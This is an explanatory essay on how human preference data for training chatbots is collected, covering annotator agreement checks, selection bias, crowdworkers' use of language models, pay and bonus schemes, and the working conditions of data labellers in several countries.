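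The RLHF projects that measured quality mostly measured workers' agreement with the researchers. The Peking University team accepted a batch of work only if it reached 90% agreement. The labelling company inspected each batch first, then the researchers checked at least 10% of it. The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to around 90% over two months.

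Much of the early trouble came from the task itself, which the researchers would have missed if they had just dismissed the workers with low scores. Workers had to decide in one step whether an answer was harmful and how it ranked against others, and they disagreed over subjects such as gun control and over whether a factual mistake counted as harm. Agreement increased by about 15% when workers first considered 14 specific kinds of harm one at a time.

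When researchers check only a sample of labels, the result also depends a good deal on chance. Suppose they check 50 labels from a batch of 500 and reject the batch if they find more than five errors. If they would agree with 90% of the whole batch, they will reject it 38% of the time. If they would agree with only 85%, they will accept it about a fifth of the time.

The 90% figure probably overstates how closely the workers' judgement matched the researchers'. If two workers each matched the researchers on 90% of pairs, they would agree with each other on at least 80%, because each would differ from the researchers on at most 10%. But the workers agreed with each other on only 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements. The researchers may have accepted labels that they would not have chosen themselves, which is easy to do when two answers are close. For WebGPT, the researchers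 completed the comparisons themselves, so its 74% figure is a stricter measure.

### Hiring people who think like the researchers

The Peking University researchers said they had not asked for 100% agreement because it was unrealistic, the labelling company could not afford it, and it risked adding the researchers' own biases to the data. They were right about the bias, but a lower threshold has the same effect to a lesser degree.

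Suppose an entry test has 20 comparisons and applicants must match the researchers on 15. Ten of the comparisons are clear, and every careful applicant gets 95% of them right. In the other ten, one answer is cautious and the other direct, and the researchers prefer the cautious one. Half the applicants also prefer caution and match the researchers on 80% of these ten. The other half prefer directness and match on only 20%. The applicants who prefer caution will average 17.5 out of 20, and nearly all of them will pass. Nearly all of those who prefer directness will fail, with an average of 11.5, although they were just as careful.

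The developer will then find that the team agrees well with the researchers and may take this as evidence that the data is good. The reward model will predict that people prefer caution, because the test excluded most of those who don't. Regular feedback and dismissals can continue this selection after hiring, as workers learn which answers the researchers like.

This is acceptable if the developer openly wants workers to apply the researchers' standard, as OpenAI did with its summaries. If the aim is to learn what users want, the requester should score applicants only on pairs with a demonstrable error, such as a wrong date or a missed instruction. The entry test could still include contested pairs, unscored, to find out how applicants differ.

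### Half the data from five people

Careful selection leaves fewer people to do the work, and some of them do far more than others. WebGPT had 56 workers, but the top five supplied about half of its data. If those five worked at the average speed, each spent roughly 500 hours on the project.

Relying on a few people has advantages. They gain experience, the researchers can discuss difficult cases with them, and their accuracy is much easier to estimate when each has labelled thousands of items rather than ten. But if someone who labels a tenth of the data tends to choose answers with many references, that habit won't average out as random errors do.

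Mor Geva and colleagues showed in 2019 that models can learn the habits of individual annotators as well as the task. A reward model may therefore seem accurate because researchers test it on labels from the same people who supplied its training data. Testing it on comparisons by workers who supplied none of that data would show whether it generalizes beyond the original annotators.

A requester can also limit how much each person does. The requester then has to train more people, and the best workers lose income. Such limits may also deter cheaters, since Daniel and colleagues cite evidence that large batches of work attract more of them than small ones.

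### Workers who ask a language model

All these methods assume that the person who passed the test is the one making the judgements, but a worker can now paste a task into a chatbot and submit the reply. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used one for open-ended questions.

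In their own survey of researchers, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of the 100 respondents who had paid crowdworkers for written answers had noticed workers using language models. The proportion was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may be missing it. These figures count researchers who noticed at least one case, so they do not show what share of answers came from a model. The full analysis covered 155 respondents, including some who had never run such a study. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

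Among the 44, the most common clues were a style that seemed typical of AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64%. Just under a third had noticed very similar answers from different workers, and the same number had noticed formatting typical of chatbots. Nine had been told by workers that they used AI. Only five had used detection software. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish people's own answers from ones written with a model's help. Detectors do much worse when someone has paraphrased the text or when it differs from the text they were trained on, and text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to detect.

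Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of these had warned workers not to use language models, and 61% had used attention checks, although a language model can pass standard quality checks. About a third had disabled copying and pasting, which makes cheating less convenient but does not stop someone with a second screen. Of the ten who had taken no precautions, five had not known what to do.

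After finding suspicious answers, 57% of the 44 requesters had excluded them from the data, 39% had rejected the work, and seven had withheld payment. A requester who rejects work or withholds payment because of a worker's writing style will sometimes punish someone who simply writes fluently. On a platform that records rejections, that worker could also lose other jobs.

The survey covers written answers, and nobody knows how common the practice is in preference comparisons. It would be harder to detect there because workers only click on a choice, which leaves no writing style to examine. The other checks could make the problem worse. A worker who submits a capable model's choices would probably pass the gold questions, and several workers using the same model would agree with one another unusually often. The requester would rate these workers as its best and might give them more work.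 The reward model would then learn another model's preferences, including any bias toward padded answers, while the developer believed they came from people.

Velutharambath and colleagues think workers' use of language models matters less for factual tasks than for tasks that are meant to capture human judgement. A worker who uses a model to spot an incorrect date may produce a better label. The requester still needs to know about it, but workers have little reason to admit it if they expect to lose their pay.

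## Paying for careful work

Gold questions and similar checks find careless work after it is done. Pay can encourage workers to be careful from the start, but it can also encourage them to hurry. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) distinguishes three types of pay scheme: a flat rate per task, pay adjusted for time spent, and pay adjusted for quality.

### Higher pay

In 2009, Mason and Watts published two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. They suspected an anchoring effect. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a 2017 review, cites later studies that also found pay had no effect on accuracy, although it seemed to affect how many people dropped out. *Pay for performance,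 satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* reports the same pattern and attributes it to workers trying to do acceptable work even for very low pay, because a requester might otherwise reject it.

Ho, Suri and colleagues got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone saw the same 50-cent offer before accepting the task. The researchers then told some workers about a bonus and others that finding a single mistake would guarantee their 50 cents.

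| Pay | Mistakes found, compared with the first row | Average cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | – | $0.50 |
| 50 cents, plus $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| 50 cents, plus $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found | 1.3 more | $0.97 |
| 50 cents, guaranteed for finding one mistake | 1.5 fewer | $0.50 |

Paying more without conditions improved the work. The conditional bonus improved it by the same amount for about half the extra money, since only about 47% of workers earned the bonus.

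The last row helps to explain why earlier studies had found no effect. Workers who knew their pay was safe found fewer mistakes, so the others had probably been working partly to avoid rejection. (Another possibility is that the guarantee suggested the requester did not expect much.) Ho and colleagues put this into a formula for what a worker gains from doing work of quality q:

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

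p is the base pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost to the worker of reaching that quality. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the requester will accept. If she isn't sure how many mistakes she has to find, a higher base pay gives her more to lose and therefore a reason to keep looking. In most of the earlier studies, the task was easy or a tutorial had given workers an idea of what was good enough, so higher pay gave them less reason to do more.

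### When a bonus helps

Ho and colleagues then varied how many mistakes workers had to find to earn the bonus. Workers found about as many extra mistakes when the target was 25% of what others found as when it was 75%, though the result for 25% was not quite statistically significant. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. Asking for "at least 5" mistakes worked much worse than asking for 25%, even though 25% of the 20 mistakes is also five. Workers did not know how many mistakes there were, so a percentage may have led them to aim higher.

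The size of the bonus mattered more. A bonus of five cents had little or no effect, and on average each additional dollar led workers to find 1.4 more mistakes. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 social and financial schemes for workers analysing the content of a text or website. Most of the schemes had little effect on accuracy, possibly because the performance bonuses were only three cents on top of a base of 30 cents.

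*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus made no difference on its own. All the bonuses were at least four times the base pay of one cent, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers' best effort. But when the bonus changed between two similar tasks, workers did better after a rise and worse after a cut. A requester who starts with a generous bonus to attract workers may therefore get worse work after lowering it.

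Whether bonuses help also depends on the task. In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, workers looked for differences between pairs of pictures, and those who could earn a bonus did better than those who got the same maximum amount regardless of performance. But bonuses had no clear effect on transcribing handwriting, where workers already got 95% of the words right, or heavily accented speech, where they got only 75% right. Listening again evidently did not help people who could not make out the words.

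Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if working harder produces better results. In proofreading, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, whereas time and quality were unrelated in the two transcription tasks. They recommend running a small pilot at a fixed rate to check whether quality rises with time spent before offering a bonus. The pilot is inexpensive, though its results can be misleading because conscientious people may both take longer and do better.

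Chatbot comparisons include both kinds of task. More effort probably helps workers check whether a reference supports a claim. Judging a medical answer is more like the accented speech if the worker lacks the knowledge and cannot look anything up. A time limit can also limit how much effort helps, as it may have done for Wen and colleagues' evaluators despite their extra pay for correct judgements.

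### Tasks, batches and hours

Crowd workers are usually paid for each task separately, but they may do more if they have a larger goal. Ikeda and Bernstein (2016), in *Pay It Backward*, recruited 300 people in Japan to answer short surveys about their mobile phone reception over 20 days. Each survey took two or three minutes and expired if the person did not respond within five minutes. One group received 50 yen, about 40 cents, for each survey. Another received 500 yen for every ten surveys completed and nothing for an unfinished set. Other groups worked towards discounts on their phone bill or towards gifts.

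People completed 49% of the surveys they were offered if they were paid for each one, and 57% if they were paid for every ten. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 89.2% and 88.6%. Paying in bulk increased the amount of work without affecting its quality, and Mason and Watts had found the same effect from higher pay. They had also compared a piece rate with a quota, which pays only for a completed set, but their quota produced better work for less money.

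Some of the saving comes from work that the requester gets free. The typical participant received 87 surveys and, at each group's completion rate, would have completed about 43 in the first group and 50 in the second. At that rate, people in the first group earned about 2,150 yen. If people in the second group ended with an average of 4.5 surveys in an unfinished set, they earned about 2,250 yen, so the requester got seven more surveys for 100 yen instead of 350. Ikeda and Bernstein acknowledged the unfairness and suggested paying part of the reward for an unfinished set. When they described all the schemes afterwards, 62% of respondents preferred to be paid for each survey.

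A piece rate also rewards speed. One worker quoted in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* said that people aim for a decent hourly income: "If the hit is underpaid, they will probably rush through".

Suppose a worker can compare two chatbot answers carefully in ten minutes and be right 90% of the time, or skim them in two minutes and be right 60% of the time. Suppose also that she can do as many comparisons as she likes and that the requester knows the right answers. The table shows what she would earn per hour on average.

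| Pay scheme | Working carefully | Skimming |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 per comparison | $15.00 | $75.00 |
| $2.50 per correct comparison | $13.50 | $45.00 |
| $15 per hour | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| $50 per batch of 20, if at least 16 are correct | $14.35 | $3.82 |

The piece rate makes skimming five times as profitable as careful work. Paying only for correct answers does little to change this, because a worker who skims completes many more comparisons. Hourly pay removes the incentive to hurry, but it doesn't reward accuracy, and a worker can stretch out the job. Only the bonus with a threshold makes careful work pay better than skimming. It is also the harshest scheme, because a careful worker would earn nothing for more than three hours' work about 4% of the time. A requester could soften it by combining a smaller bonus with hourly pay.

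### Paying workers for matching one another

The bonuses in the table require known answers, which a requester usually doesn't have when asking for preferences. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* points out that the requester may not understand a task well enough to evaluate the work, and could also abuse the power to decide who gets paid. Peer prediction avoids both problems by paying each worker according to how her answer relates to other workers' answers.

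The simplest version pays a worker $1 if her judgment matches that of another worker chosen at random. Suppose workers are choosing between a cautious answer and a direct one, and past experience suggests that 80% will prefer the cautious one. Each worker treats her own preference as evidence about other people's. If she prefers the cautious answer, she thinks there is an 85% chance that the other worker does too. If she prefers the direct answer, she thinks the chance that the other worker prefers the cautious one is only 60%, but that is still more than half.

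The peer truth serum pays more for matching on an unusual answer. It divides the reward by the share of workers expected to give that answer, so a match on "cautious" pays $1 / 0.8 = $1.25 and a match on "direct" pays $1 / 0.2 = $5. The table shows the worker's expected pay under each rule.

| What she really prefers | Simple matching: says "cautious" | Simple matching: says "direct" | Truth serum: says "cautious" | Truth serum: says "direct" |
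|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | $0.85 | $0.15 | $1.06 | $0.75 |
| Direct answer | $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.75 | $2.00 |

Under simple matching, a worker who prefers the direct answer earns more by hiding that preference. The developer would then see less disagreement than there really is. Under the truth serum, both kinds of worker earn the most by being honest, if others are honest too.

But this depends on how many other workers she expects to share her answer. A worker who knows her taste is unusual, perhaps because few of the others come from her group, may think that only 10% of them will choose the direct answer. She can then expect 0.9 × $1.25 = $1.13 for saying "cautious" and 0.1 × $5 = $0.50 for telling the truth. The rule gives people with a minority view a reason to be honest only if they believe the view is more common than the requester expects. Even the worker in the table,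 who can expect to earn more by being honest, would go unpaid 60% of the time, compared with 15% for someone in the majority.

Workers can also coordinate. If they all say "direct" every time, each earns $5 per comparison, four times the $1.25 they would average by answering honestly. A requester can adjust the expected shares as answers come in, which lowers the $5 reward to $1, or check whether workers give the same answer to everything. Neither measure stops workers from agreeing on a rule that varies from pair to pair, such as choosing the longer answer.

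The experiments are more encouraging than these examples, at least for tasks with a right answer. Shaw and colleagues found that workers were more accurate when they had to think about how others would respond and had money at stake. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, the peer truth serum increased accuracy by up to 80%. It corrected biases that many workers shared, which collecting more answers cannot do. But preferences have no right answer, so these results do not show that the peer truth serum would make workers report them honestly.

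### Paying workers for matching themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a worker's choices with her earlier ones. In its model, a worker considers each pair of chatbot answers carefully with probability η and otherwise picks one at random. When she is careful, her choice is like that of a random member of the population, so there is no single right answer. The developer wants η to be high but cannot observe it.

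One way to estimate η is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. The probability that the worker and the expert agree is

P(agree) = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how clear the pairs are and how far the two people's tastes coincide. The other way is to show the worker some pairs twice. The formula is the same except that 1 − δ replaces c, where δ is the probability that a careful worker has in effect forgotten her preference and guesses the second time.

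The difference is large when the answers are close. Suppose the worker and the expert would each choose the better answer with probability 0.80, so c is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. A worker who is always careful agrees with the expert on 68% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 64.4%. Telling these workers apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes nearly 1,900 expert judgements. If δ is 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues use in their main calculations, the two workers repeat their choices on 99% and 89.2% of pairs, so about 60 repeated pairs are enough.

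Liu and colleagues applied their model to four preference datasets, using the data or existing preference models to estimate how clear each pair was. For three of the datasets, they calculated that even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 expert judgements per worker. They argue that checking that many every week would be impractical for workers who label about 1,000 pairs a week. The fourth dataset had clearer pairs and needed far fewer. Self-consistency did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the Peking University data, where most of the pairs were close.

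This advantage depends on δ being small. People who disagree about close pairs may have stable but different tastes, as the model assumes, or they may each be unsure and answer differently on different days. If a careful worker repeats her choice on only 68% of pairs, as in the earlier example of repeated questions, then 1 − δ is 0.36 and self-consistency is no better than the expert.

The model's other weakness is its assumption that a worker who isn't trying answers at random. This leaves out workers who always pick the longer answer and therefore pass every repeated question. The omission is more serious when the requester pays for consistency than when the requester only measures it, because payment gives workers a reason to adopt such a rule.

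Liu and colleagues next asked how the developer should turn these scores into pay. They compared two contracts. A binary contract pays a base salary and adds a bonus if the worker passes a test, such as being consistent on enough pairs. A linear contract pays in proportion to the score. The benchmark is what the developer would gain if it could observe η directly and pay for it. With n checked pairs, each contract falls short of this by an amount that shrinks in proportion to:

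- 1 / √(I × n × log n) for the binary contract
- 1 / (I × n) for the linear contract

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much each check reveals about η. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 reduces the shortfall to a quarter of its original size with the linear contract, but only to about 44% with the binary one. Liu and colleagues also proved that no contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

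The shortfall exists because workers dislike risk. A careful worker can fail a test through bad luck, so the developer has to pay her more on average to compensate for that risk. If she cared only about her average pay, a suitable linear contract would reach the benchmark with any number of checks.

This result differs from the table of hourly earnings, where the threshold bonus came out best, because the worker in that example had only two options, careful work or skimming, and a single threshold separates them well. Frick and colleagues (2023) had shown that binary contracts are best when workers choose among a limited number of effort levels. Liu and colleagues let η take any value from 0 to 1, so a worker who is already safely above the threshold gains almost nothing by being slightly more careful, whereas a linear contract rewards every improvement.

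Their numerical experiments agree with the theorems, but these are calculations based on the researchers' assumptions about how much workers dislike effort and risk and how much developers value quality. The researchers did not test the two contracts on real workers. Ho and colleagues did test threshold bonuses on real workers, but only on tasks with known answers and without a linear contract for comparison.

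### Pay in the feedback projects

OpenAI paid its workers by the hour for both the summaries and WebGPT. A piece rate would have strongly rewarded skimming, especially in WebGPT's long comparisons. Hourly pay does not reward accuracy either, but workers on the summary project could lose their jobs if they agreed too little with the researchers. The prospect of keeping the job works like the bonus in Ho's formula.

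Liu and colleagues suggest that their model could help explain the business of data companies such as Scale AI, Appen and Outlier, but they tested it on preference datasets and invented examples, not on those companies' contracts. Buying from such a company involves two agreements, one between the developer and the company and another between the company and its workers. The terms Lambert describes are part of the first agreement and include weekly deliveries, which give the company a reason to encourage its workers to be quick.

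A time limit can penalize careful work even when workers are paid by the hour, because those who exceed it in effect earn a piece rate. Suppose a company pays $15 an hour but counts no more than five minutes for each comparison. A worker who needs ten minutes to check the references earns $1.25 for the comparison, or $7.50 an hour, while one who finishes in five minutes earns the full $15.

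## Working conditions and their effect on the data

A job advertised at $15 an hour pays less than that if the worker spends unpaid time waiting for tasks or taking entry tests. Researchers measured some of this unpaid time on Mechanical Turk and built tools to help workers deal with bad requesters. Workers on language model projects have since made many of the same complaints. There is far more evidence on whether such conditions wrong the workers than on whether they make the data worse.

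### What workers earned on Mechanical Turk

Early estimates of crowd workers' pay relied largely on what workers said they earned. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) instead used logs from a browser extension that showed workers the hourly rates of tasks. The extension recorded when 2,676 workers accepted, submitted or returned about 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4.2% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

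Most requesters paid better than this, but a few posted huge batches of very low-paid tasks. The median requester paid $4.57 an hour for submitted work, and the average was $11.58. Transcribing data paid a median of $1.24 an hour, while tasks such as rating products and evaluating videos paid $8.94. Comparing chatbot answers is more like rating than transcribing, so the overall median may understate what Mechanical Turk workers could earn from preference data.

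Most of the unpaid time went to tasks that workers started and then returned, which made up 12.8% of tasks but 32% of recorded time. The logs did not record why workers returned them, though unclear instructions and broken pages are likely reasons.

The 32% is probably too high. Workers often accepted several tasks at once and held some in a queue, so the recorded times overlap. Counting overlapping time only once cuts the total from about 144,000 hours to 98,000 and raises the median wage to $2.11. But Hara and colleagues counted time between tasks only when the gap was under a minute, which leaves out longer searches for work. A median of about $2 an hour is therefore a fair estimate for time spent on tasks but too high for the whole working day. The extension did not record whether answers were correct, so the study cannot show whether low pay led to worse work.

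### Rejection without appeal

Irani and Silberman (2013), in *Turkopticon*, asked Mechanical Turk workers what they would put in a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Of the 67 who replied, 35 said requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. The question encouraged complaints, so the answers are better evidence of what bothered workers than of how often it happened. One large requester told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than he had paid for the task. The head of a crowdsourcing company said his team used complaints to find faults in its checking software, but rarely reversed a rejection.

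Hara and colleagues found that requesters had rejected only 0.6% of the tasks with known outcomes. This low rate is consistent with workers' complaints, because a rejection also lowered the approval rate they needed to get other tasks. Some workers may have returned tasks to avoid that risk.

Workers used the term "mass rejection" for when a requester rejected many of a worker's tasks at once. Mass rejections did the most damage to people with short records. Suppose a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and a requester then rejects 80 of her tasks. Her approval rate falls to 92.6%. If most good tasks require 95%, she needs another 520 approvals in a row to qualify for them again. With the same 80 rejections, someone with 100,000 approved tasks would still be above 99.9%.

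### Turkopticon

Requesters could see a worker's approval rate, but workers had no such information about requesters. Irani and Silberman built the browser extension Turkopticon to let workers review requesters. It added a button beside each requester's name that showed workers' ratings of how well the requester communicated, how generously and promptly they paid, and how fairly they approved work. Reviewers also had to write a comment. The site partly hid reviewers' email addresses to protect them from retaliation. Experienced workers moderated the reviews because some requesters had been reviewing themselves.

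A single scale did not suit everyone, since a worker in India might consider $2 an hour generous when an American would not. But the tool fitted easily into the way people already chose tasks, and at its peak 20,000 workers used it each month, according to Irani's later history, also titled *Turkopticon* (2025).

Its founders had hoped that Amazon would build protections for workers into the platform. They also worried that they were helping to legitimise Mechanical Turk by making it safer to use. Irani writes that after ten years Amazon had done nothing about the causes of the problems workers reported, and had in effect left volunteers to deal with the problems.

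Workers began taking over the project in 2019 and campaigned against mass rejections. They asked Amazon to limit how many rejections from one requester could count against a worker, suggesting ten a day. They collected a few thousand signatures and met Amazon's representatives, but the company made no commitment in three years. In 2022, a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. According to the organisers, Amazon admitted six months later that the rejections were wrong but refused to compensate anyone. The requester avoided paying about $700, and the rejections stayed on workers' records.

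The organisers had more success with individual cases. They persuaded Amazon to restore some accounts that it had suspended by mistake, and sent it weekly reports on requesters who approved unusually little work. Turkopticon also helped workers avoid bad requesters, but it did not change Amazon's rules.

### Dynamo

Changing the rules would have required workers to act together. For *We Are Dynamo* (2015), Salehi, Irani and colleagues spent more than a year talking to workers about why this was difficult. Many feared that Amazon would suspend them, and some thought that higher wages would drive requesters away. Workers also belonged to rival forums, whose members had different ideas of what a good worker should put up with.

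The researchers built Dynamo, a site where workers could organise under randomly generated names. To join, a worker completed a task on Mechanical Turk and received a registration code, which proved she worked there without linking her account to her new name. Anyone could propose an idea in 140 characters. An idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favour, as long as fewer people had voted against it.

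In six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. The first began after an academic added made-up reviews to Turkopticon for an experiment. Workers responded by writing guidelines for academic requesters on subjects such as fair pay and privacy, and 171 workers and 45 researchers signed them. At least one requester then cited the guidelines in a survey. In the second campaign, workers wrote to Jeff Bezos about their lives and work. Twenty-one published their letters on the site, and the press covered the campaign.

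Both campaigns nearly failed. They slowed when the next step required too much work, and attempts to speed them up started arguments. The guidelines stayed half finished until one worker spent 20 hours completing the draft. Salehi and colleagues set deadlines, wrote passages that others could undo and mediated disputes. They concluded that software could not replace this work. Dynamo showed that strangers on a task platform could agree on demands, but that they needed trusted organisers with time to spare. Salehi and colleagues did not measure whether pay or treatment improved.

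### Data workers in Kenya and Venezuela

In January 2023, TIME magazine reported on workers in Kenya whom OpenAI had hired through Sama, a San Francisco company, to read and label text describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers Earning Less than $2* (2023) recounts that the lowest-paid earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had helped develop a tool for detecting harmful content, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). Sama advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company that had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

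OpenAI used this work for ChatGPT's content filter. It shows that a developer could offer some workers close contact with its researchers while others did more distressing work through a contractor for far less money. It is not evidence of how OpenAI treated the people who compared InstructGPT's answers.

Kenyan workers have since formed the Data Labelers Association. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had spent eight hours a day labelling pornography and then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. He described insomnia, post-traumatic stress and damage to his marriage. The association, whose members often earn only a few dollars a day, wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. In a report by the news agency AFP, reproduced by Casilli in *New Report by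 AFP*, another Kenyan worker, Ephantus Kanyugi, said he had received no mental health support while labelling images of corpses and crime scenes.

These accounts show what the work can involve, but they come from a few people, several of them campaigners, and do not establish how common such harm is. Non-disclosure agreements make better evidence hard to collect.

Venezuela became a major source of data workers during its economic collapse. Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, began studying them after a colleague noticed unexpectedly heavy traffic from the country to data-work sites. In his book *Platform Extractivism* (2026), he argues that the platforms profit from economic crises. In an interview by Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, he also argues that similar terms of work are spreading to doctors and lawyers.

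### Data workers in the United States

Higher wages do not necessarily bring secure work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Most worked for contractors such as Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, in jobs that included rating chatbot answers and search results. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

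| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Receive pay when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Receive no pay for taking qualification tests | 53% |
| Have had their employer suspend them | 31% |
| Find the standards for keeping their job completely clear | 14% |
| Get tasks they lack the training for at least once a month | 83% |
| Receive no mental health support from their employer | 62% |

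A worker with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. This is well above what Hara and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk, where unpaid time without tasks also reduced hourly earnings. Workers were again suspended without explanation. One former worker for Outlier, a platform for training AI models, lost three months' work and got back in only because a manager who knew him intervened.

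The union recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. It also has an interest in the results, and the report contains no replies from the companies. The percentages are therefore unreliable as estimates for the whole industry, though they show that these problems also occur in richer countries.

Workers with specialist knowledge were not always treated better. One worker with a doctorate said her employer had sought experts in particular areas of biology, then given almost all of them the same tasks as everyone else. A worker at Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI, was teaching a model to do a recruiter's job. Independent contractors earned a median of about $21 an hour, but 56% were not paid for time spent in training.

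### Warning workers about harmful material

Some developers need people to read disturbing text, if only to teach a model to recognise it, but they can at least tell workers what to expect. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a composite case in which a worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds herself reading messages to a suicide hotline.

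Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people from universities and companies who design tasks that can expose workers to upsetting content. The designers had no shared standard for deciding what needed a warning. Many relied on their own sense of what was upsetting, worded their warnings in very different ways, and learned of any harm only from indirect signs after workers had finished. Prolific prompts requesters to say whether a study contains disturbing content, whereas Mechanical Turk offered less guidance. University ethics boards review some academic tasks, but much of this work is done inside companies, which those boards don't oversee.

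Many of the designers thought warnings could reduce data quality. One plausible reason is that a warning deters the people most sensitive to the material, leaving a group that judges it less harmful. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's workers for their ability to notice harmful content, and such people may also find it more distressing. A requester who hides the risk keeps a more varied group but denies its members the choice to decline. A better remedy would be to warn everyone, pay more for the task and record how many people decline.

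Researchers have also tested ways of reducing exposure, such as blurring images or muting sound. These do little for someone who has to read a description of abuse to label it. For text, limiting the hours and letting people stop probably helps more.

A warning gives workers a real choice only if they can refuse without losing work. In the union's survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign, and a Telus worker said there might be no other tasks. Anthropic's researchers had handled this better by inviting people who were provoking its model to switch to the helpfulness task. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, recommends health standards for high-risk data work and binding international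 rules, which would make it harder for companies to avoid protections by moving the work abroad.

### Whether poor conditions make the data worse

Poor working conditions can be unfair to workers without making the data worse. In a study by Ho and colleagues, proofreaders found more mistakes when they could lose their pay than when it was guaranteed. Someone paid $1.32 an hour to read about child abuse may also label the text accurately. If data quality were the only reason to treat workers well, those who work carefully despite poor conditions would have the weakest claim to better treatment.

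AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that poor working conditions make AI systems worse. Their evidence is workers' accounts of why they could not do the job properly, and they did not examine any labels.

Time pressure is the most convincing of these reasons. Employers gave 69% of the respondents an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these workers said the estimate was often too short to be accurate. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length answer, half the time a typical WebGPT comparison took. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said his employer told him and his colleagues to ask Google's Gemini when they did not know something, so that they could finish in five minutes. Requesters elsewhere were trying to stop workers from using chatbots.

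Some workers skip tasks they cannot finish in time rather than label them carelessly, but this leaves long and difficult answers to workers who are willing to rush. Paying only for success can also distort the data. Another Outlier project gave workers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing if they failed, which gave them a reason to count doubtful cases as misbehavior.

Not knowing the pass mark may make workers try harder, as with Ho's proofreaders, but extra effort will not help much if they don't know what counts as a good answer. One GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover many of the answers she saw. The Peking University project offers better evidence that clear criteria matter, because its workers agreed more often after the researchers broke a confusing question into specific kinds of harm.

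Workers also need to know enough about the subject to judge an answer. According to the union's report, Google had encouraged raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 told them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows this instruction could rate a medical answer highly for its clear writing without noticing that the treatment it recommends is wrong.

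The evidence on turnover is weaker. Respondents had been with their employer for a median of one year, but this figure covers only people still in the job, and in a growing industry many of them will be new. Experience probably helps, since Dow and colleagues' reviewers improved with practice when they had feedback. An employer can lose this benefit even when nobody leaves. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at evaluating a model's answers, but her employer then moved her to different tasks every day.

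The evidence makes it likely that short time limits and poor instructions damage preference data, but it does not show by how much. Data companies could measure the effect of time limits by randomly assigning workers different limits for the same comparisons and counting the errors each group misses.

### Better terms

Some workers have had better conditions. Those on OpenAI's summary project, for example, had hourly pay and direct contact with researchers. Hourly pay alone is not enough, since many workers in the union's survey also had an hourly wage. It helps most when it covers the time a careful judgement takes, including training and waiting.

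Workers have also won improvements by organising. In 2023, raters who evaluate Google's search results got their first pay rise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. In 2024, Accenture employees who worked on Google Help negotiated a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay. The contract also bans software that monitors their keystrokes and mouse movements. Researchers had recommended similar logging to catch careless crowd workers, so an employer under such a ban has to judge people by the work they hand in.

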